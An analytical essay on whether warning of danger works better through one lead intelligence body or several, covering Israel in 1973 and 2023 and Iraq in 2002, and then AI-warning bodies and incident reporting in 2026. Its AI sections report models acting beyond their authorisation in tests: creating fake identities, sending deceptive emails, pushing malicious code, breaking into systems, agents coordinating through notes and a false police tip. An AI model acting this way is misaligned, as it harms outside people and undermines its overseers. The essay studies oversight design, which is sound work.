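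The head of the devil's advocate unit reached more senior people. In The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he recalls arguing four times that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, in two meetings and in papers on September 21 and 26 that went to decision-makers in the army and the government. By his account, he argued that Hamas saw Israel and Saudi Arabia moving toward normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority recovering, and had reason to disrupt both. He had access to the leaders but seems to have argued mainly from Hamas's motives. A paper that also used the operational evidence from V, who had little rank, would have been harder to dismiss than either warning alone.

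More clues came the night before the attack, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Army investigators counted five warning signs that reached Aman and Southern Command, and officers explained them all away, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| About 9 p.m. | The army learned of unusual activity in Hamas's communications network |
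| About 1 a.m. | A regional Shin Bet summary noted signs of preparation for an attack, but judged that Hamas did not want to escalate |
| 3:03 a.m. | Shin Bet told the army, the police and the National Security Council that the activity might point to offensive action |
| 4:30 a.m. | Shin Bet's director discussed a possible small raid or kidnapping, and the service sent a special team south |
| About 6:30 a.m. | The attack began |

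The 3:03 message did not include the scale or time of the attack. Shin Bet also admitted that two abnormal signs that night were left out because it and Aman had pooled their intelligence poorly.

### What the Israeli inquiries say, and where they conflict

The army published its main inquiries in February 2025. One of them found "no one who saw or detected any sign" of the attack in advance, even at the lowest level, which is hard to reconcile with V's email or the reports from the border. In November 2025, a panel of former senior officers under Sami Turgeman rejected that inquiry. The panel found that the army already had high-quality intelligence and that good analysis of it "could and should have led to an alert", as quoted in JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the panel rated only 10 of the army's 25 inquiries as fully professional.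 I find the panel more convincing because some of the warnings it relied on were in writing before the attack.

But the panel did not examine how the army worked with other security agencies or with politicians, according to a statement carried by Israel National News. Those relationships matter most to the question of structure. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that another army inquiry, led by Roni Numa, has examined the handling of "Jericho Wall", and that Numa has blamed much of the failure on reliance on technology.

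There has been no broader investigation. In June 2026, Israel's High Court ruled that the state comptroller had exceeded his authority, which halted several of his audits (The Jerusalem Post, *Englman exceeded authority in October 7 probe, High Court rules*). On the third anniversary of the attack there was no state commission of inquiry, and critics feared that evidence was being lost (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

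Each of the three positions can find support in what is known. Shin Bet's inquiry said that it was responsible for warning of terrorism and the army for warning of war, and that nobody had adjusted this division as Hamas grew into something like an army. Advocates of a lead body will recognize the confusion between the Army and Navy in Hawaii in 1941. (Shin Bet also had an interest in placing war warnings on the army's side of the line.)

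Supporters of redundancy can cite the same inquiry's complaint that there were too few rival assessments. They can add that Israel never carried out the Agranat reforms properly, so 2023 was not a fair test of them. That is true, but supporters of consolidation defend the American reform of 2004 in the same way.

Betts's followers can cite the role of politicians in the 2023 failure. Israel's leaders had long believed that Hamas valued its rule over Gaza too much to risk a war, and Roll thinks this mistaken assessment came to a considerable extent from them. Three months before the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the army to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that psychological and organizational causes reinforced each other, and that political leaders then missed a second opportunity to prevent the surprise.

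Bar-Joseph points out that in 1973 the head of Aman overruled many people who saw the danger, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong along with its chief. A second channel to the prime minister might have solved the problem of 1973. It would have done much less in 2023, because most of the people using it would have given the same answer as the chief.

### The cases side by side

| | Israel, 1973 | Iraq, 2002 | Israel, 2023 |
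| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | Miss | False alarm | Miss |
| Who held the signals | Aman, field intelligence, Mossad | Several US agencies; German intelligence for Curveball | Aman, Shin Bet, border observers |
| Who judged them | Aman alone | Many agencies in a joint estimate | Aman and Shin Bet, with Aman dominant |
| Who dissented | Officers inside Aman and Southern Command; Mossad's chief | State and Energy on the tubes; State on the nuclear program | The devil's advocate unit, "V", border observers |
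| What leaders heard | War was unlikely, until the last morning | A confident estimate with dissents attached | Hamas was deterred, with written dissents from one small unit |

The table shows that no arrangement guarantees success. A government can have several assessing bodies, recorded dissent and a devil's advocate and still be wrong. The table does not show how often each arrangement fails.

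### Why three failures prove so little

Historians chose these cases because they were disasters. Suppose that governments with one assessing body face 50 dangers and miss 10, while governments with several face 200 and also miss 10. The first group misses 20 percent of its dangers and the second misses 5 percent. But a researcher who studies only the 20 failures will find half of them under each structure and may conclude that structure makes no difference. Comparing the rates requires counting the 230 successes too, and many of those stay secret.

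Dahl's objection to studying only failures also applies to dissent. Someone dissented in each of these three cases, but someone probably dissents before most correct estimates too.

Shin Bet's figures on Hamas's communication devices are a small example of how hindsight works. About 45 devices were active by October 5, 2023, compared with 38 during the Jewish holidays of 2022 and 37 during Ramadan in 2023. An alarm set at 40 would have gone off before the attack but not on the other two occasions. But even if the number of devices were unrelated to attack plans, there would be a one in three chance that the highest of the three counts came just before the attack.

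Hamas was also preparing to attack during the seemingly quiet periods. It had planned to invade during the holidays of 2022 and again at Passover in 2023, which fell within Ramadan, but postponed both times to prepare its elite force better. An alarm set to go off at 35 devices would therefore have appeared to give two false alarms, and nobody could have scored those warnings correctly without captured documents.

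The effect of structure is also hard to isolate because other things change with it. Between 1973 and 2023 Israel reorganized its agencies, but it also acquired different leaders, a fortified border, far more electronic surveillance and an enemy that had studied its assumptions. Center for Israel Education (2025) lists six findings from the army's inquiries, three of which the Agranat Commission had also made. The repeated findings, such as missed warning signs and underestimating the enemy, could equally result from Aman's continuing dominance or from habits that no reorganization would change.

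Israel's record since 2023 is also hard to explain by structure. Its intelligence agencies contributed to striking successes against Hezbollah in Lebanon under much the same division of labor that had failed in Gaza. Israel had given the northern front more resources for years, which seems to explain the difference better than structure does. The comparison is imperfect, though, because finding targets for one's own attack is a different task from warning of someone else's.

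Official inquiries may also overstate the importance of structure and analysis because of what governments ask them to examine. The WMD Commission looked for pressure on analysts but had no mandate to judge how policymakers used the intelligence. The Turgeman panel did not examine politicians, and the Agranat Commission declined to consider ministers' responsibility to parliament. These reports could therefore understate how much leaders contributed to the failures.

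### Evidence that would do better

Researchers could learn more by comparing how different governments judged the same danger. American and Israeli agencies both assessed the threat from Egypt in 1973. In 1990, American, Kuwaiti and Israeli agencies all took Iraq's buildup for a bluff, which suggests that their differences in structure mattered little. In 2022, the United States expected Russia to invade Ukraine, while France and Germany did not. Researchers would learn more from a few dozen such cases, including threats that came to nothing, than from another study of Pearl Harbor, though the governments would still differ in their sources and politics.

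Reviewers with access to the files could also draw several hundred old estimates at random, record how many bodies had worked on each and whether any dissented, and only then check the outcomes. They would need about 200 dangers under each structure to distinguish, by the usual statistical standards, one that catches 80 percent of dangers from one that catches 90 percent. No country has faced that many surprise wars, so most of the cases would have to be smaller events such as coups, missile tests and border clashes.

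When a government reorganizes only part of its system, the rest can serve as a comparison. For instance, historians could check whether Israeli estimates improved more on the subjects Mossad's new research unit covered than on those Aman still handled alone. For a stronger test, a government could choose at random which routine questions get a second team.

The same files would show how much attention a dissenter deserves. A president should read every recorded dissent if one in three is right, but if only one in fifty is, a busy official can reasonably skip them, even if the correct one warned of a disaster. The public knows that the head of Israel's devil's advocate unit was right in September 2023. A future commission should also find out how many times the unit had challenged Aman's assessments in the years before, and how often it was wrong.

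## Who would warn about dangerous AI at the end of 2026

Governments created the first bodies to warn about dangerous AI only in late 2023, so historians have almost no record of such warnings to study, compared with decades of old estimates about armies. These bodies watch for models that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and for models that act against their developers' wishes in ways that are hard to stop.

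The company that built an AI model usually has the best evidence that it is dangerous. Satellites can detect an army massing on a border, but not a model running on its developer's computers. Companies also test and use their most capable models, called frontier models, before anyone else can. To warn in time, a warning organization therefore needs access to unreleased models or to the company's records, which the company can often refuse.

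### The Super Intelligence Force

The nearest thing to a lead body in the United States is the Super Intelligence Force. President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, announced it on October 4, 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its powers were still unclear a day later, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026).

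Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office had lost much of its staff that summer, chairs the Force. The charter it adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders had already told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability".

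The Force's leaders work directly for the president, so a warning from it could reach the president without passing through many offices. But no public account describes the Force as having its own testing staff, so it would mostly judge what companies chose to send. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and the Force has not named a penalty for late reporting.

It relies instead on an accord that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed with Trump in late September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding". Officials from the Force met the companies again in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says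 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. An auditor may see much more than a government tester does, but the company will be paying the auditor, and a warning that goes only to the company's board does not reach the government.

### The NSA's classified test

The government's main plan for examining models before release comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers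 can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. This is voluntary because the order rules out any mandatory license.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The director must, however, consult other officials, including the head of CISA. Secrecy is also useful because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. That justifies hiding the questions, but it is a weaker reason to hide how the government chose the threshold.

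Officials briefed the companies on the finished framework in early August and decided not to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its contents, citing people familiar with it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. Several officials run the review, rather than a single agency. The White House later withheld key documents from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

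The framework has gaps that matter for warning. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall such a model once people have copied it, so a warning before release is especially valuable. Companies are also supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, by which time their own staff may have been using them for months. The framework would reportedly limit employees' access during the review, but that covers only the last of those months.

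The third gap is that the order's test covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers could stay below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against attacks. It adds that a voluntary system may miss dangers if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short. The order also provides no new money, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the work.

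The NSA has its own uses for these models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). His remarks did not establish that the testing program was fully running. The agency was already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. That experience should make it a good judge of whether a model can hack. But because the agency uses such models, it has a reason to want them built, which could make it slower to call one too dangerous.

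Even the NSA can lose access to models. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. A dispute unrelated to the NSA's testing could therefore cut off the evidence it needs for a warning.

### The Commerce Department's center, and CISA

The United States also has a civilian office that tests AI, in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It is also industry's main contact in the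 government and is supposed to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation, so it both tests companies' products and defends their interests abroad.

The center appeared to have good access to models in the spring. In May it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had provided for access to major models before and after release. On paper, the center overlaps with the NSA on hacking and covers weapons that the NSA's test does not.

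In practice the center has little capacity. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, who heads the center's parent institute, replaced him as acting director, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The center also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

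Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that someone had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, because a finding might reach the president sooner but never reach the public. If the reports are accurate, the White House alone could close the center, the NSA and the Force as warning channels.

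The latest assessment on the center's page covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The assessment is useful because the order's framework apparently doesn't cover such models, but by the time the center finished it, anyone could download the model.

CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency, helps hospitals, utilities and government offices protect their networks, so it could carry a warning to the people who have to act on it. The June order gave it a role in designing the classified test and required it to issue directives on defending federal systems. But Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the Super Intelligence Force have left CISA out. Experts told Geller that the Force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. CISA may still be involved privately.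 If it isn't, the Force could know that a model threatens water systems and have no practiced way to tell thousands of local operators what to fix.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by the comparison with the American center. The institute publishes much of its research, but it gets unreleased models by agreement and has no legal power to demand them.

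The institute has published evidence that embarrassed both its partners and itself. Nolan reports that the institute found two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute stressed that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors and were not separate incidents. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters.

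Warning bodies exist to find signals like this, and the institute reported it within about a month. It also shows that testing can create danger. As with Sagan's jet engines, each extra tester who removes a model's safeguards adds another chance of harm outside the laboratory. The institute says it is building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes a growing debate over whether the institute is still fit for purpose. The institute keeps Britain informed about what American and Chinese developers are doing, but calls for regulation are increasing. The difficulty with regulation is that companies may share more with a friendly tester than with an inspector who can punish them. But a tester who depends on their goodwill has a reason to soften its findings, and a company that expects a damaging finding can withhold its next model.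 The July results are some evidence against softening, though the public can't see what the institute leaves out.

### The European Union's right to raise an alert

Unlike the other governments, the European Union has an independent group with a legal right to warn. Its AI Act set up a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which bring stricter duties. The alert must give the facts and reasons behind the suspicion.

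The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model through an interface or its source code, and require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine developers of such models began in August 2026. An alert from the panel does not oblige the Commission to do any of this.

The arrangement separates judgment from action, so a commissioner who would rather avoid a trade dispute can't stop the experts from putting their concern in writing. But the panel has no laboratory full of unreleased models. It can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and otherwise has to work from published research and outside tips. The Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. It is much less clear what the panel could learn about a model that an American company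 uses only among its own staff. (United Nations panels also study AI.)

| Body | Access to unreleased models | Publishing | Superior | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Intelligence Force | No known testing of its own | Statements; has commissioned a report | The president | No public figure |
| NSA | If the developer agrees, for up to 30 days | Classified test | Secretary of defense | Secret; nothing new in the order |
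| CAISSI | If the developer agrees | Has stopped | Commerce Department; reportedly also a White House office | $10 million a year |
| CISA | Consulted on the NSA's decisions | Directives and public advice | Secretary of homeland security | Nothing new in the order |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | Yes | Science and technology department | About $80 million a year |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access to models it supervises | Yes, except for trade secrets | European Commission | Part of the Commission's budget |
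| EU scientific panel | Only through the Commission | Sends alerts to the AI Office | Independent members | Paid by the Commission |

None of these bodies has both guaranteed early access to models and the freedom to publish. The bodies that see models earliest depend on the companies' consent. The European panel has the strongest right to warn but sees the least.

### What companies have to report

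Testing before release can't reveal everything a model will do afterward, so governments also need incident reports. Several laws require them, with different deadlines.

| Rule | Incidents covered | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the most urgent cases, a suitable authority |
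| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

California defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury caused by loss of control or theft of a model, and harm resulting from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This last category is valuable because it covers a danger before anyone gets hurt. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, a risk that nearly every other arrangement misses. But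 the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a state emergency office could have an important clue that officials in London and Brussels don't know about.

Most of what the public learned in 2026 came from companies and journalists. At a conference in August, OpenAI researchers explained how the company's agents had come to break into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to an account Nolan cites, agents struggled with security tasks during tests of an unreleased model in early May and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, this became a message board where they shared partial exploits and divided up work. The first signs were on OpenAI's own computers about three months before it described them in this detail.

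Independent evaluators give some protection against a company that overlooks or hides signs that its AI is dangerous. METR, a nonprofit in California, tests how well models work on their own, and Apollo Research in London tests whether they scheme against their developers. Both depend on companies for early access, and contracts can limit what they publish. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text.

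Evaluators can also share a fault. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside firm, misconfigured a security test and accidentally gave the model internet access. Irregular said it was the same type of mistake that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If several developers rely on the same firm or testing setup, safety checks that appear separate can fail together.

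### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Fortune* reported the incident in October in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. The incident shows how a small but real warning sign moves through these arrangements.

Two organizations had the evidence at the same time. The police had the tip, which was marked as spam, and Anthropic could have found out that its model had sent it. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". On October 9 the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covered this case and others on real websites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

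Collection was slow, and the company then judged its own case, issued the warning and took the first action. None of the government bodies seems to have been in a position to catch the incident earlier. The Super Intelligence Force did not exist in July. The NSA's test measures hacking ability before release, and Haiku 4.5 had been on the market since 2025. Nobody died or was injured, so California's rules on loss of control would not have applied, and the state's 15-day period begins only when a company discovers an incident. A tip that police discard as spam would also be hard to call a serious incident under the European rules.

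The narrow rules are defensible. If every odd action by a model required a report, officials would get an enormous number of reports, nearly all about harmless actions. A false tip matters mainly when it forms a pattern with other cases.

| Event in 2026 | Who could see it first | When the public learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents left one another notes that helped them coordinate, from early May | OpenAI | Details in August |
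| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions, in July | UK AI Security Institute | By early August |
| Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip, in July | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | October |
| Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company's systems | Meta and Irregular | Early August |

The table resembles the 9/11 Commission's account of who held which clue, except that three of the four clues were public by August 6, when Nolan put them in a single newsletter. Anyone could then see that models from three developers had acted against outside systems or people during tests. Voluntary disclosure partly replaced a central file, though it could not include the tip, which was still undetected or unreported.

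The Force sent companies its message about delayed notification the week after Anthropic's October report. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan. A working reporting system could shorten only the part of the next delay that comes after a company notices what its model did. The two-month delay in Philadelphia included the time Anthropic took to notice.

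### Which steps have one body and which have several

Britain's institute, two American agencies and private evaluators can all test a model, which provides redundancy for detecting dangers that show up in a test, such as skill at hacking. But usually only the developer collects information about what a model does inside the company, and the others learn what the developer chooses or has to tell them.

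The United States has centralized the decision on whether a model's hacking ability crosses the official threshold. The British institute, the European AI Office and private evaluators can reach their own conclusions about that ability, but they can't compare them with the threshold, which is classified. Judgment about other dangers is spread across organizations. For example, CAISSI and the British institute both study biological risks. No one in the American government is clearly responsible for loss of control, although the science advisers' report may change that.

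Issuing a warning is the most decentralized step. A company, an evaluator, the British institute or the European panel can each raise an alarm without the others' agreement, so the rule is in effect "any one suffices". They have no common threshold, and a confidential report to California or an alert to Brussels may never reach Washington. No American body has a clear public duty to issue a warning, and the civilian center that used to publish its findings no longer does.

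A few people would decide whether to believe a warning and act on it. In Washington they would probably be the president and the officials who lead the Force, in Brussels the Commission, and in London ministers. A developer can shut down its own closed model within hours, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government has already required Anthropic to suspend access to one. Nobody can shut down an open-weight model after its release. The only action left is to protect hospitals, utilities and other targets one by one, and that work is divided among thousands of organizations.

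## One lead AI-warning body or several: what each position recommends

Each of the three positions suggests a different way to get a warning about a dangerous model in time to stop it.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked an early version of this question about international rules for AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They thought efficiency and political power favored a central institution, but that it risked being slow and brittle and would have difficulty getting members to join if its rules were strict.

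The same difficulty arises within one country when testing is voluntary, because a developer can avoid the strictest tester. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to Britain's AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. This may not have been a reprisal for the institute's embarrassing August report on Mythos 5, since the institute had also paused its riskiest tests by then. But it shows how easily an evaluator that relies on voluntary submissions can lose the chance to test a model.

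### A lead agency with compulsory access

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has proposed an agency that could not be bypassed. In a September 10 post, he called for a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and airplanes, and for certification before a model's release that its developer can contain it (Khanna, 2026). Later that month he described a planned bill to CNBC. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the agency would license both the training and the deployment of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency.

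Those auditors would fill the largest gap in the present system, where usually only the developer sees what a model does inside the company. Licensing training would also give the agency a say months before there is a finished model to test.

Other members of Congress would put the lead body somewhere else. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a mandatory testing program in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. The Energy Department already has secure laboratories, so it could probably start sooner than a new department could.

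Full consolidation also needs a single desk for incident reports. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in June 2026 to create a federal framework for reporting AI incidents, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. If the lead agency ran the desk, its staff could compare reports from several developers as they arrived, the way a journalist did with that summer's incidents.

The main weakness is that the agency would be judging its own decisions. If it warned that a model it had licensed was dangerous, it would be admitting that the license was a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' objection to the NSA is that its director both sets the standard and applies it. This objection applies even more strongly to Khanna's agency, which would write the safety rules, grant the licenses and receive the auditors' reports.

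### Several evaluators who can publish

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed adding federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to the NSA's testing program as outside assessors. These centers' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. They also have secure facilities and staff who know the subject. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

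The proposal would provide a competent but only partly independent second opinion. The centers would have their own staff and perhaps their own methods. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centers and already has contracts with them, so they would share a source of money and a superior with the agency they were checking.

The full redundancy design would give each evaluator its own legal right to test a model, its own budget and a right to publish without permission from the developer or the lead agency. Parts of it have support in Washington. Senator Maria Cantwell wants continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked for compulsory independent evaluations and for states to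 keep the power to add their own rules. State rules are another kind of redundancy, since California would still collect incident reports even if federal interest in them faded.

Anthropic's experience provides some evidence that a second reader helps. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth case from January. The company noticed the gap because it had to hand over its records, before METR had read any of the missed transcripts.

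Two organizations can also learn more from the same evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 test runs at UK AISI. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses on October 23. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had recognized the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A minister who received a single agreed report might never have learned of this disagreement.

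### Triggers agreed in advance

Someone who accepts Betts's argument would assume that some warnings will come too late and that leaders will ignore others. The government and developers should therefore agree beforehand on what will trigger a response, how to halt a model and how to recover if they can't halt it.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, defines some triggers. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Those three are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, and loss of control. If this definition became law, an official could not dismiss a loss of control because nobody had been hurt.

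Representatives Ted Lieu and Moran have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Slowing a system would be one of the small steps that Wirtz recommends when warnings are uncertain.

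A kill switch cannot shut down a stolen or open-weight model, so the design also needs recovery plans. Water plants could practice running their pumps by hand, and hospitals could keep offline backups. Organizations that rely on a model also need a way to work without it. Otherwise officials will hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of hospitals use.

A firm trigger could greatly reduce the government's failures to act. In the earlier example, where a leader acts on three in four correct warnings, the government fails to act on 40 percent of dangers with one warning body and 25 percent with ten. If an agreed trigger turned 95 percent of a single body's warnings into action, the government would fail to act on only 24 percent.

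But somebody still has to declare that the trigger has occurred, and that person will face the same pressure as a leader deciding whether to believe a warning. People also tend to base triggers on the last danger, so the triggers may not fit the next one.

### One evaluator sees it and two do not

Suppose a company plans to release a model in 30 days. Evaluators A, B and C each have it try ten times to attack a simulated water plant. The model can write a working attack, but does so in only 5 percent of attempts.

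Each evaluator then has a 40 percent chance of seeing the attack at least once. All three miss it 21 percent of the time, exactly one sees it 43 percent of the time, two see it 29 percent of the time, and all three see it 6 percent of the time. The most likely result is therefore a split in which one evaluator sees the danger and two don't, even though all three are equally competent.

Here A sees a working attack once, while B and C see nothing. A's result is also ambiguous, because the simulated plant ran old software and real plants may have fixed the flaw.

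| Design | Who learns of A's result | Who decides | Where the warning can be lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead agency | The agency's incident desk | The official who licenses the release | The desk averages the three results, or the official wants the release to go ahead |
| Several evaluators | Anyone who reads A's report | The developer, unless an official can stop the release | Readers count two evaluators against one |
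| Agreed triggers | The office named in the rule | The rule, unless someone grants an exception | The wording does not cover a single result from a test |

The lead agency has the best chance of resolving the ambiguity. It can compare the three setups, demand the developer's own test records and ask a water utility what software it runs. But this assumes it has three teams. An agency with only one team would have a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing, and no outsider would be able to notice.

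Suppose there are three evaluators, A, B and C, and only A finds an attack. A can issue a warning without anyone's approval, and B and C can read how A ran the test and try it themselves. But A's report can't include the attack itself, so outside experts may have trouble judging the report. The developer can also truthfully say that two of three evaluators found no problem.

The triggers in the FRONTIER Act might not apply. Nobody has stolen the model or lost control of it, and it hasn't deceived its developer. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack on one town's water might cause less harm than that. A trigger written for this case would require a repeat test before release after one working attack on essential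 infrastructure.

The decision-maker can use the table to judge how seriously to take A's report. It gives the chance that the ability is real when A reports it and B and C don't, assuming that there was a 10 percent chance before the tests that the model had the ability and that each evaluator reports a false sighting 5 percent of the time.

| Chance that an evaluator detects a real ability | If B and C fail independently | If B and C always see or miss it together |
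| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 7% | 27% |
| 40% | 26% | 36% |

If evaluators are good at finding real abilities, independent negative results from B and C outweigh A's positive one, and the chance that the AI has the ability falls below its starting value. If evaluators often miss real abilities, the chance more than doubles despite the negative results. When B and C use the same benchmark (a standard set of test problems), their two results may count as only one. A decision-maker who knows how the evaluators voted but not what methods they used can't tell which of these estimates is closest to the truth.

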